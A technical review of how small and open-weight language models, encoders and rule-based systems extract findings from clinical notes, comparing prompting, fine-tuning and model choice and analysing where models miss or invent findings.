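Newer open-weight models in this study tended to have higher precision and lower recall than older ones. Qwen 2.5 72B found 58.4% of the true conditions, while its predecessor, Qwen 2 72B, found 68.5%. The newest models tested date from about the start of 2025, so the trend may not have continued. A clinic that upgrades should still check whether the new model misses more conditions. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that models able to process images did worse on these notes than text-only models of the same family, size and age.

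The recall figures are less certain than the comparisons between models. Only one person labelled each note, and nobody measured how well the two annotators agreed. Even GPT-4 found only 61% of the conditions, and some of its apparent misses may come from debatable labels.

### Prompting and the difficulty of the task

Spaanderman and colleagues tried six ways of prompting each model. They used prompts with no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) and three examples (few-shot). In chain-of-thought prompting, they asked the model to reason step by step. For self-consistency, they repeated that reasoning at slightly different temperatures and combined the answers. They also used a prompt graph, which split the form into linked questions so that an earlier answer could determine the next question. For instance, the model might get a question about tumour thickness only after confirming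 that there is a melanoma.

| Method | Ranked first, out of 105 | Gain over zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 6 | – |
| One-shot | 13 | 6.5% |
| Few-shot | 28 | 5.1% |
| Chain-of-thought | 10 | 8.2% |
| Self-consistency | 11 | 6.1% |
| Prompt graph | 37 | 12.7% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 13% for both few-shot and prompt-graph prompting, but the detailed results support that figure only for the prompt graph. The gains also seem to come only from the cases where each method ranked first, so a clinic that picks one method in advance should expect smaller gains. The prompt graph is also slower. It took 37.6 seconds per report on powerful data-centre cards, compared with 4.5 seconds for few-shot prompting. For 10,000 reports, that is more than four days instead of about half a day. It makes sense to start with a few good examples in the prompt, and a prompt graph is worth building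 for fields the model still gets wrong.

The task mattered more than the model or the prompt. The best combination of model and prompt for each use scored between 0.70, for Dutch soft-tissue tumour reports, and 0.95, for liver tumours. On the melanoma reports, the best combination scored 0.98 for the mitosis count, a number that pathologists write down, and 0.30 for report revision. Some of this spread comes from the scoring, because the study used different measures for categories, numbers and free text. But people also found report revision hard, and their agreement was only 0.59.

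In the liver tumour study, the team raised the score by going back and forth between the prompt and the reference labels, using each to find gaps in the other. This probably made the questions clearer, but it may also have inflated the score if the team refined the labels on the same reports it used for testing.

Spaanderman and colleagues describe their best results as comparable to expert annotation. For melanoma, the model scored 0.81 and the annotators 0.76. However, they scored the model against the annotators' agreed labels but scored the annotators against each other, which is a harder test. If two annotators each get 90% of yes-or-no items right and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on only 82% of items, while an equally accurate model will match the correct labels on 90%.

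### Models adapted to medicine

Developers usually make a medical model by training a general one further on medical text, often including exam questions. Most extraction results suggest that medical models are worse than general ones at reading clinical notes, although few studies compare models of the same size and origin.

In the 15-model study, the medical models scored 0.73 against 0.77 for the small general models, despite being larger on average. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025) compared models closer in size, counting a report as correct only if every requested field was right. With a prompt alone, the general Llama-3.1-8B averaged 55.8% across four types of report, while Llama-3-8B-UltraMedical averaged 39.1% and PMC-LLaMA 13B only 16.7%. Both medical models were built on models older than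 Llama 3.1, which may explain some of the difference. UltraMedical did far better than the general model on prostate scans (75.4% against 28.5%) but far worse on bone marrow reports (9.2% against 76.6%).

Other results are mixed. In *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents* (2026), MedGemma and the general-purpose Qwen 3 scored almost the same at linking text to standard medical codes (29.9% and 28.6%). In the Swiss hospital's tests, plain Phi4 was the best at extracting adverse events. But the medical model MediPhi-Instruct was the best open-weight model in Corbeil and colleagues' test of doctors' orders.

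A likely reason for the poor results is that medical training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. Medical knowledge and instruction-following depend on the same parameters, so if the medical material contains few requests for an answer in a fixed form, training on it can overwrite what the model learned from such requests earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing ordinary instructions into the medical material, or by averaging the new parameters with the original ones.

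Liu and colleagues used prompts with strict rules about output format. One required the model to choose tissue sites from a list of four and forbade any explanation, so a model that identified the right sites could still fail by adding a sentence. They did not test whether this explains the medical models' scores, but a clinic can easily check for it in the models it is considering. If a medical model's answers contain the right findings in the wrong format, constrained decoding may fix this, but if the findings are wrong, the clinic should use another model.

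### Fine-tuning on local labels

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than any choice of prompt, but memory used to be an obstacle to it. Elvas and Carvalho (2026) report in their review, *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, that training every parameter of Llama 3.1 8B requires more than 140 GB of graphics memory.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers, called matrices. For one such matrix W, LoRA uses

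W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

Here A and B are narrow matrices, r is their rank (the length of their short side) and α sets the strength of the change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts only about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. B normally starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins. A variant called QLoRA also stores the unchanged parameters at 4 bits each. Elvas and Carvalho report that it cuts the memory for training an 8-billion-parameter model to 12–13 GB, which fits on an ordinary 16 GB graphics card.

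Liu and colleagues built Strata, a free software library that applies LoRA to clinical extraction, and tested it on real reports from two American medical centres. Trained medical students labelled three of the datasets, and a haematologist labelled the bone marrow reports. Another medical student then labelled each test set independently. The paper doesn't state the sampling temperature. The percentages below are the share of reports with every field correct.

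| | Breast pathology | Kidney pathology | Prostate MRI | Bone marrow pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt only | 42.9% | 75.0% | 28.5% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 91.5% | 87.5% | 91.5% | 89.4% |
| Second human annotator | 75.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 84.0% | 80.6% | 93.1% | 86.7% |
| Reports used for training | 391 | 95 | 172 | 289 |
| Training reports needed to match the second annotator | 100 | 95 | 43 | 72 |

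The fine-tuned model averaged 90.0%, compared with 86.1% for GPT-4 and 81.9% for the second annotator. Training took one to three hours on a single professional graphics card and cost an estimated $0.80 to $2.40.

The paper claims human-level results from 100 or fewer training reports, but the 90.0% average came from the full training sets. The team also labelled 71 to 293 further reports of each type for development, which they used to write the prompts and choose the training settings. One of these settings, the learning rate, controls the size of each adjustment during training, and changing it from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered one version of the model's average from 89.3% to 5.0%. A clinic that copies the published settings could use a smaller development set, but it would still need some labelled reports for development and others for the final test.

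The model and the second annotator were both scored against the first annotator's labels, so the model's higher score doesn't mean that it read the reports better than a person. The model had learned from hundreds of labels that probably followed the same conventions, while the second annotator had only the written instructions. On breast reports, most of the gap came from one question about which tissues the pathologist had examined. Human errors on that question often involved leaving out a lymph node. If the training labels contain a consistent mistake, the model will learn to repeat it.

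Fine-tuning also makes the model specific to one task. Each form had only two to four questions, all about one kind of report. When Liu and colleagues trained a single model on all four kinds of report, the kidney score fell to 73.6%, below both the second annotator and the untrained model. A hospital that adds a new item to its form would have to label more notes and retrain the model.

### Dictionaries and hand-written rules

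The best-known older system is cTAKES, a free program that needs no training on local notes. *The Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support Tool Using Natural Language Processing*, a protocol for screening hospital patients for substance use, describes its steps. The program splits a note into sentences and words, tags each word's part of speech, and forms candidate phrases. It then looks up the phrases in a large dictionary of medical concepts and returns a code for each match. The codes preserve some context, since "heroin use" and "history of heroin use" have different ones.

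Older systems such as cTAKES can do well on named diseases. In *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes*, Reátegui and Ratté (2018) measured a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.89 for cTAKES on a public set of patient records, after grouping related concepts.

Smoking status is harder because the word "smoking" appears in the notes of smokers, former smokers and people who never smoked. Researchers have tested extraction tools on it for two decades. Zeng, Goryachev and colleagues (2006), in *Extracting principal diagnosis, co-morbidity and smoking status for asthma research*, reached 90% accuracy with an early tool on 150 discharge summaries, but they left out summaries that gave too little information, for which the right answer is "not documented". Dávila-García, Schuelke and Wilcox (2026), in *Lightweight open-source large language models versus cTAKES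 for information extraction*, compared small language models with cTAKES on the same task.

In *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records*, Dong, Delange and colleagues (2026) compared rules, a trained encoder and a prompted language model on smoking and five other items. They used 12,119 sentences from real hospital records in Rennes, France. Medical specialists labelled the condition in each sentence as present, absent or unknown, with "former" as an extra option for smoking. The encoder was CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT. The language model was Mixtral 8x7B, which is much larger than the small models covered here and ran on a 40 GB graphics card.

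The encoder was the best method overall. Its F1, averaged so that each status counted equally, was above 0.94 on five of the six items. The exception was a family history of cancer, which had very few positive examples. Rules scored 0.94 on it and the trained models only 0.73. The comparison may favour the rules a little, because the annotators started from labels the rules had produced. The shortage of examples is still a plausible explanation, because an expert can write a rule for "father died of lung cancer" without having seen an example, while an encoder has to learn the pattern from labelled sentences.

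Labelling whole sentences was also quick, at 1.2 to 2.9 seconds each. At that rate, one person could label the sentences for a condition, about 2,000 on average, in roughly 40 to 100 minutes. Marking the exact words of each finding took 7.8 to 16.5 seconds per sentence in other systems.

### Trained encoders

*Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compared encoders with language models trained on the same labels. Five annotators, supervised by a medical student, marked problems, tests, drugs and other treatments in 1,588 notes, most of them real, along with details such as doses and negations. The models had to find each item and then link it to its details. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama models with QLoRA and ran them at temperature zero. The table gives F1 for exact matches.

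| Source of test notes | Training notes from that source | Items: Llama-3-8B | Items: BERT | Details: Llama-3-8B | Details: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 1,292 | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.936 | 0.898 |
| MTSamples | 96 | 0.869 | 0.833 | 0.787 | 0.670 |
| MIMIC-III | 25 | 0.843 | 0.810 | 0.859 | 0.808 |
| i2b2 | 0 | 0.852 | 0.798 | 0.739 | 0.703 |

Llama's advantage in finding items was under one point when more than a thousand labelled notes from the same source were available, but more than five points on notes from hospitals that neither model had seen. A language model starts with broader knowledge of how people write, which helps most when there are no labelled local notes.

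The 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about five times as much computing time as BERT to process the 175 test notes, and used 0.14 kWh of electricity compared with BERT's 0.03. At those speeds, 100,000 notes would take about ten days on one data-centre card with Llama and two with BERT. The paper's headline figure of 28 times slower applies to the 70-billion-parameter models. Hu and colleagues recommend BERT where labelled data is plentiful and a language model where it is scarce.

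On a machine without a graphics card, the difference in speed can determine which model to use. Elvas and Carvalho ran five models on an ordinary laptop, using 20 real Portuguese reports in which an oncology specialist had marked 149 findings. MediAlbertina, a 1.5-billion-parameter encoder already trained to extract clinical items in Portuguese, finished in 79 seconds. Four quantised Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, prompted with two examples at temperature zero, took between 30 minutes and two hours.

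The encoder was also more accurate, with a recall of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.43, while none of the Llama models had a recall above 0.09. Still, two-thirds of the encoder's 302 reported findings were wrong. The test was small and difficult for the Llama models, which had to give each finding's position in the text as well as its name. Any answer that remained unreadable after several attempts counted as empty. But the review part of the same paper describes a similar result in German pathology and radiology reports. Trained encoders reached an F1 of 0.78 on those reports, while prompted models of up to 12 billion parameters reached at most 0.30, again because they missed most of the findings.

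Prompted models scored better on the American notes, which is consistent with these results because the tasks differed. Mukherjee and colleagues asked about one condition at a time, whereas the Portuguese and German tests asked for every mention of every item. Small models are much better at answering a direct question than at finding everything.

### Matching the method to the finding

A hospital can use a different method for each item on its form. The best choice depends on how predictably doctors write the item and how many labelled examples the hospital has.

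| Type of finding | Labels for training | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Drug names, scores and other items with standard wording | None | Rules or a dictionary |
| Rare items with recognisable phrasing, such as family history | A handful | Rules |
| Items that doctors describe in many different ways | None, or a few examples for the prompt | A prompted model of at least 7 or 8 billion parameters, with one question per item |
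| Common conditions whose status depends on the sentence | Several hundred sentences or more | A trained encoder |
| Several linked fields from one type of report | About 50 to 400 reports | A fine-tuned small model |

Hand-written rules are worth testing even when a language model is available. In the ALS study, hand-written search patterns had a higher F1 than any of the 26 small models. Writing and maintaining such rules takes an expert's time.

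An encoder makes most sense when there are many notes to process and the questions will stay the same for years. It may need fewer labels than people expect. One study in Elvas and Carvalho's review found that improvement slowed after about 439 labelled sentences. But for rare findings, even a much larger random sample may contain too few positive examples, as happened in Rennes.

A prompted model is the quickest way to answer a new question and the easiest to change. It suits exploratory research, or a first pass that staff will check. If the form then stops changing, the corrected answers can become training labels for an encoder or a fine-tuned model, provided someone has also checked the notes for findings the prompted model missed.

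A system can also combine methods. Elvas and Carvalho describe a design in which a small trained model handles the clear cases and passes only the difficult ones to a large language model. On general extraction benchmarks, this raised F1 by an average of 2.4% without running the slower large model on every text.

Picking the best of many candidates inflates its score, much as tuning a prompt on the test notes does. Suppose ten methods all have a true recall of 80% and a clinic measures each on 200 true cases. The best could score about 84% by chance alone. The clinic should therefore measure the chosen method again on labelled notes that it didn't use in the comparison.

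## Where small models miss findings

Two models with the same recall can miss very different findings. A registry built from the output of a model that misses a fifth of all findings at random will undercount each finding by about a fifth, while a model that misses the last few drugs on long lists will leave the sickest patients with the least complete records. A clinic with labelled notes can look for such patterns by sorting the misses according to list length, wording, position in the record and how common the finding is.

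### Findings that never reach the model

Some findings never reach the model. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) traced every missed drug to the first step that lost it, using readers built on models of 270 million to 2 billion parameters. The production version missed 70 drugs, 45 of them on handwritten prescriptions. Only two of those 45 reached the model in readable form. For the other 43, either a check on the text recognition rejected the prescription or the recognised text lacked the drug's line. On typed sheets, the model caused 22 of the 25 misses, mostly by mistaking a header, clinic details or advice for a drug name.

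A note that is too long for the model has a similar effect. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-Poro-2-8B answered 74.5% of questions correctly on the shortest quarter of records and 0.9% on the longest quarter, where the text exceeded its input limit. Findings can also disappear after the model answers, when software stores an unreadable answer as an empty list. A clinic should rule out these causes before it blames the model or rewrites the prompt.

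### Long medication lists

Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, asked five open-weight models to list the drugs that each of 200 synthetic patients was currently taking. A patient simulator had generated the records, so the status field of each prescription provided the correct answers without annotators. The patients had at least ten years of prescriptions and 1 to 16 active drugs, with a median of five. The models had 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, were quantised to 4 bits, and ran at temperature zero.

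Pator wrote every record in four formats. Raw JSON kept the nested structure that hospital systems use to exchange data. A table had one row per prescription, and a timeline listed prescriptions from oldest to newest, one per line. A narrative described each drug in a plain English sentence, with the active drugs first under their own heading. Each cell below gives mean precision, then mean recall, in per cent.

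| Model | Raw JSON | Table | Narrative | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 73.0 / 59.3 | 81.1 / 62.6 | 76.2 / 66.7 | 77.0 / 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.9 / 66.8 | 96.5 / 83.4 | 93.2 / 90.3 | 96.1 / 81.0 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3 / 90.5 | 95.6 / 91.8 | 95.1 / 94.5 | 97.2 / 90.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 / 99.3 | 99.0 / 98.5 | 98.5 / 98.5 | 87.5 / 87.4 |

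Precision was higher than recall in 15 of the 20 combinations and equal to it in the other five, four of which were cases where BioMistral scored zero on both. For any one patient, precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of correct drugs, so precision is higher whenever the model lists fewer drugs than the patient takes. These results therefore mean that the models tended to list too few drugs.

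Pator counted a drug as correct only if its name matched the record exactly. Under this rule, a misspelt drug counts as both a missed finding and an invented one. Suppose a patient takes ten drugs and the model lists six, one of them misspelt. Precision is 5/6, or 83%, and recall is 5/10, or 50%. If the scorer accepted the misspelling, precision would be 100% and recall 60%. Exact matching lowers both figures, but the gap between them comes from the four drugs the model left out.

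The rule distorted one result. With the timeline, Llama-3.3-70B scored zero for 25 patients, although most of its wrong entries were real active drugs with extra text in the name, such as a code number. Unreadable answers also lowered the averages, because they scored zero on both measures. Phi-3.5-mini gave 33 unreadable answers on raw JSON, where its mean precision was 73%. Pator takes this to mean that roughly 27% of the drugs the model listed were wrong, but its mean precision on the readable answers was about 87%.

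Switching from raw JSON to the narrative format raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.72 to 0.91 and its number of perfect lists from 87 to 153. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, from 0.92 to 0.95. The narrative had an unfair advantage because its heading already separated current drugs from old ones, which was most of the task. But the plain table didn't separate them and still brought Mistral-7B to 0.88, so most of the gain came from removing the JSON. Thirteen of the JSON inputs exceeded the model's 32,000-token limit, but they can explain at most 6.5 points of the 19-point F1 gain.

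The small models missed a larger share of a patient's active drugs when the patient was taking more of them. Mistral-7B's recall fell from 0.96 for patients with one active drug to 0.24 for those with eleven. Llama-3.1-8B's fell to about 0.80 for patients with ten or more, while Llama-3.3-70B's stayed almost perfect up to 16. Mistral-7B's drop is steeper than the ceiling of roughly 7 to 10 drugs that Pator describes would produce. A model that stopped after eight drugs would still have a recall of 0.73 at eleven, but Mistral-7B found fewer than three of the eleven on average. Few of the 200 patients can have had exactly eleven drugs, so the 0.24 is a rough figure.

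Recall did not change with the length of the patient's history, from 10 years of records to more than 25. Pator concludes that the models had trouble writing out the list, not reading the record. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), which is not about medicine, offers an explanation. A model that writes a free-form list has no criterion for deciding whether the list is complete. At temperature zero, it ends the list as soon as ending it is more probable than adding another drug.

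Missed drugs tended to have long names. When the input was the narrative, 37% of the names Mistral-7B missed were over 50 characters long, compared with 22% of those it found. Exact matching may account for some of this, since a long name gives more chances for a copying error. But exact matching can't explain why the smaller models missed hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood pressure tablet, more often than any other drug. When the input was raw JSON, Mistral-7B left it out for 34 of the 53 patients taking it.

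BioMistral-7B produced no usable output in any format. For more than half of the patients it generated incoherent text, and for others it repeated the prompt. Its developers had trained a Mistral model further on medical papers without instruction tuning afterwards. The failure is an extreme case of the catastrophic forgetting that can affect medical models.

Pator's input was a structured record, and real notes are messier, so recall on them may well be lower. Long lists cause misses in real notes too. In one discharge summary in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, sliding-scale insulin was 18th on the list of admission medications, and the extracted list had no insulin entry.

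### Position in a long record

Other studies did find that models miss more in long records. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) tested six model variants and found accuracy of 59.5% when the answer was 20–30% of the way through the patient's record and 37.6% when it was 70–80% of the way through. The effect was strongest for laboratory values and medications. The 95% interval for the gap is wide, at about 18 to 45 points, but well above zero.

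Longer records may lower small models' scores more than large models' scores. In the Finnish tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 61.3% on the shortest quarter of records to 40.6% on the longest, while Llama-3.1-70B fell only from 96.4% to 93.8%. The longest records belonged to different patients and came with different questions, so length may not be the only cause.

Length may hardly matter for a large model reading single documents. *MedicalBench* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.02) between the length of a note and the accuracy of GPT-5, a commercial model. The main difficulty was evidence that the note only implied. A clinic that extracts findings from one short note at a time is probably less likely to miss findings because of where they appear in the text than one that feeds in whole charts.

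### Context and negative findings

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, measured how much of a patient's account is kept when a model extracts it into a form. In July 2026, they had 12 open models of 3 to 24 billion parameters fill in a fixed JSON form, using greedy decoding. A Gemini model had written the synthetic source texts by retelling 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patient voices, one concerned with money and work, the other with family and tradition. Another Gemini model compared the form with the text for 100 cases in each voice.

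When the JSON was readable, it kept 75% of the facts on average, with individual models ranging from 67% to 80%. Only 1.9% of extractions kept every fact. The 75% average could explain this low rate, since if each fact had an independent 75% chance of being kept, all the facts in a 14-fact text would be kept only 1.8% of the time.

Most of the lost facts were context, namely exposure details, negative findings and the type of scan. The form and prompt caused some of these losses, because the form had no field for exposures and the prompt excluded home remedies. But the form had a list for absent symptoms, and the prompt required the models to include every symptom the patient denied, so the models were responsible for the missing denials. When a model omits a denial, a three-value form records "not documented" instead of "no".

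The models kept 80% of the facts from the clinician's version and 72–73% from the patients' versions, which were more than twice as long. Patients also phrase denials in ways that are easy to misread. In one case, the clinician's version stated that the patient denied hallucinations, while in the family-centred version the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Of 11 models, 8 gave the right diagnosis with the clinician's wording and only 2 with the patient's. Most of the other nine chose a dementia known for causing hallucinations.

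The same models kept more facts when they rewrote the account as prose (96% from the clinician's version and 81–84% from the patients' versions), so they could find many of the facts missing from their forms. But the rewriting prompt also asked for exposures and remedies, so the format may not account for the whole difference. Clinicians also didn't check the Gemini model's judgements. Fox and colleagues found that such judges often overlook missing facts, so the true share kept may be below 75%.

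Small models can also miss facts that are scattered through a note. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), a system filled in a fixed form for 199 test cases and missed 485 items. It left out 382 of them (79%) and gave the wrong value for the rest. Many of the misses involved evidence that was implicit or spread over several places, especially for fields such as gastrointestinal symptoms and mobility. However, 147 of the 485 were mismatches in codes or formats where the extracted content could be clinically correct. Like Pator's misspelt drugs, these mismatches also inflated the count of invented items.

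### Narrative wording

The way a clinician phrases a finding also affects whether software extracts it. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) studied this in *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* with RoBERTa, a trained encoder. RoBERTa marks passages in the text rather than answering prompts, so the results are only indirect evidence about small language models that answer prompts. The study used real discharge summaries in which annotators had marked medical decisions such as starting a drug, naming a diagnosis or advising the patient. The test covered 6,851 passages from 53 summaries.

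Elgaar and Amiri measured style by the share of stopwords, common words such as "the", "if" and "you". Advice such as "if you have chest pain, you should call your doctor" has a higher share of them than shorthand such as "started amoxicillin".

| Type of passage | Recall, exact match |
|---|---|
| Fewest stopwords | 58% |
| Most stopwords | 24% |
| With a hedge ("possible", "may") | 37% |
| Without a hedge | 48% |
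| With a negation | 40% |
| Without a negation | 49% |

When Elgaar and Amiri compared passages within the same category of decision, the effects of hedges and negations largely disappeared, but the effect of stopwords remained. However, exact matching required the model to mark the same words as the annotators, and it is harder to agree on where a long sentence begins and ends than on the name of a drug. When partial overlap counted as a match, overall recall rose from 48% to 71%, and the gap between the two styles shrank from 34 points to 12. The 12-point gap is more relevant for a checklist, where nobody has to mark the exact passage.

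The encoder found 27.6% of test results and 13% of treatment goals. It found 47.8% of passages giving advice to patients, about the same as its overall recall, although the paper singles out advice as a blind spot. A clinic looking for its own weak points should therefore measure recall by type of finding before it looks at style.

Some shorthand is also difficult for small models. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, a study of Japanese primary care notes, suggests that Gemma 2 2B struggled partly because doctors list several findings and then negate them all at once, as in "fever, cough, rash: none". A model has to apply "none" to every finding in the list.

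### Rare symptoms

The Japanese study also attributes low scores to symptoms with very few positive cases, such as chills, dizziness and rash. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*, compared rare and common symptoms across more models. They tested 12 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits and run at a temperature of 0.2. Each model read 1,000 real chief complaints from Wuhan, which are short statements of why the patient had come. Two people with public health degrees labelled six symptoms in these texts and agreed closely (mean kappa 0.92).

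Most models had an F1 above 0.8 for diarrhoea. For nausea, every model scored below 0.5 except Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B with examples in the prompt. Examples also helped with rash, which models often failed to detect with the most basic prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models have seen less training text about rare symptoms.

A model can find most cases of a rare symptom and still have a low F1 on it. Suppose a model has 90% recall and 95% specificity for every symptom. For a symptom present in half of the notes, its precision is 95% and its F1 is 0.92. For one present in 2% of notes, false alarms outnumber true cases, so precision drops to 27% and F1 to 0.41.

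Zhang and colleagues, who tested models in Wuhan, report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. Llama-3.1-8B, given instructions but no examples, had an average F1 of 0.40 but a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Since specificity can't exceed 1, its average recall must have been at least 0.82, and most of its errors must have been false reports. Llama2-Chinese-7B had an F1 of zero and a balanced accuracy of 0.50 with the basic prompt, which means it found essentially nothing.

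In Zhang and colleagues' study, recall rose by about 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.4) with each extra billion parameters when the prompt included examples. In the American notes that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, larger models had much better precision but barely better recall. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues counted unreadable answers as "no symptoms". If the smallest models gave more unreadable answers, this would lower their recall however well they read the notes. The two studies also differed in language and in the mix of model families.

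Recall may be lower in routine use than in this study, because Zhang and colleagues sampled from complaints they had selected by keyword as possibly mentioning intestinal symptoms.

### Whether larger models miss findings too

Llama-3.3-70B copied out long medication lists almost perfectly, so a larger model can fix that problem. A larger model helps less when the task is to collect facts from many notes and decide which ones matter. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models at their default settings on 508 questions about de-identified patient records from Stanford. A Gemini model wrote the questions and reference answers, and physicians checked them.

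Claude Opus 4.7, a large commercial model, had the highest recall, at 78% of the reference facts. Qwen 3.5 27B, which is slightly too large to count as small, reached about 74%, and the low-cost commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reached only 43%. The models left out facts far more often than they made them up. They gave many facts that were not in the reference answers, but in a sample of 50 questions covering all the models, an automated check found support in the record for 99.2% of these added facts.

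Recall was about 12 points lower for questions that required facts from several encounters. For example, when asked about a patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported two alcohol-related episodes but left out two later admissions with normal levels of lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis. A doctor relying on that answer might too readily attribute the patient's new pain to another attack. In other cases, the model missed a fact that was in the text it received, surrounded by repeated passages. Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked a 2019 lung function test when it read all the recent notes, but found it when a search step supplied only the relevant passages.

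Some of the missing 22% reflects disagreement about what a good answer should contain. Cahoon and colleagues wrote alternative reference answers for 87 questions, had physicians approve them, and scored each response against the reference answer it matched best. Average recall rose by 12 points, but omissions remained common.

Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, report even higher omission rates. Ten models with 27 billion or more parameters summarised the records of 200 synthetic patients. The researchers compared the summaries with a list of key findings that a program had derived from the medical exam questions behind each record. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 45% of the findings and Gemma 3 27B left out 62%, while every model's rate of invented findings was below 1%.

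Those omission rates are weak evidence about extraction, because anyone writing a good summary leaves things out on purpose. When seven physicians summarised 13 of the patients, their average F1 against the same list was 0.05, far below the 0.39 to 0.55 the models scored on the full set. Listing each patient's diagnoses is closer to extraction, and model size made a bigger difference on that task. Gemma 3 27B had a recall of 35%, compared with 79% for the best models.

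A large model can invent more findings than it misses. In *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Llama 3.3-70B had a recall of 0.86 but a precision of only 0.63 on 500 notes. The larger gpt-oss-120B had almost the same recall, 0.87, but a precision of 0.89. *Development of a benchmarking dataset for symptom detection using large language models* tested nine models on transcribed consultations. For the three most common symptoms, misses outnumbered false detections in every case except Llama-3.1 8B on cough, where the prompt gave no guidance on borderline cases such as a cold or bringing up sputum. A clinic therefore can't assume that a model's list is incomplete but accurate until it has counted both misses and false detections on its own notes.

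## Where small models invent findings

A false entry in a model's output can come from a word in the note, an item in the prompt or a required field in the form. The table illustrates the common types with the note about the 58-year-old man with a cough.

| How the invention arises | What the note or prompt contains | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads a denied symptom as present | "Denies chest pain" | Chest pain: present |
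| The model gives the patient a relative's or past illness | "Father died of lung cancer" | Lung cancer: present |
| The model draws a conclusion that the note does not | "Short of breath on the stairs since yesterday" | Heart failure: present |
| The model copies an item from the prompt | A worked example that lists warfarin, which the note never mentions | Warfarin: present |
| The model fills in a default where the note is silent | Nothing about penicillin | Penicillin allergy: no |

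### Stated findings and implied ones

In 2023, researchers used locally run Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters to look for signs of worsening liver cirrhosis in 500 real patient histories from MIMIC-IV. They asked the models about five features, and three clinicians made the reference labels. Doctors named cirrhosis and ascites (fluid in the abdomen) outright, but they often described the other three less directly, for instance writing "pain in the RUQ" for pain in the right upper part of the abdomen. These results are for the largest model, with no worked example in the prompt.

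| Feature | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Liver cirrhosis (stated) | 100% | 96% |
| Ascites (stated) | 95% | 95% |
| Shortness of breath (often implied) | 87% | 96% |
| Abdominal pain (often implied) | 84% | 97% |
| Confusion (often implied) | 76% | 94% |

The model missed implied features more often than stated ones, but it invented both at about the same rate. Only 19 of the 500 patients had ascites. The model would correctly report it in 18 of them, but at 95% specificity it would also falsely report it in about 24 of the other 481. With a worked example in the prompt, specificity rose to 99%, which would reduce the false reports to about five.

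The 7-billion-parameter version was much worse. In one comparison of prompt layouts, its best accuracy on ascites was 82%, or about 90 errors in 500 histories. Only 19 patients had ascites, so at most 19 of those errors were misses and at least 71 were inventions. The word "ascites" appeared in those 19 patients' histories and no others, so a keyword search would have made no errors, and the model can't have been misreading denials such as "no ascites".

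### Denied symptoms

A note that rules out a finding still names it, so the model has to connect that name to a cue such as "denies" or "without". *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (Das, Ahmed and Sakib, 2025) gives an example from a real discharge report. Staff had monitored the patient without antibiotics for more than 24 hours, but the open-weight model Falcon wrote that he had received antibiotics for 24 hours.

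Some denials don't use an ordinary cue word. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists "(–) Metastasis" and "Nontumoral lesion" among its examples from radiology reports. The researchers tested several models on 1,200 real, human-labelled reports from a Taiwanese hospital group. Gemma 4 31B, which is slightly above the small range, had an F1 of 0.957 at temperature zero with ten examples in the prompt. The commercial GPT-5.3 Chat reached 0.974, and encoders trained on 4,200 labelled reports reached 0.982 to 0.985. The researchers had tuned the prompt on GPT-5.3 Chat, which may have put Gemma at a disadvantage.

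In *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, Diaz Ochoa, Layer and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on German emergency notes. The weakest was a smaller model, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, which ran on a hospital's own servers. A fine-tuned encoder was the best at detecting negation. Two annotators had labelled 150 real notes, but the test used only 15% of them, or about 22.

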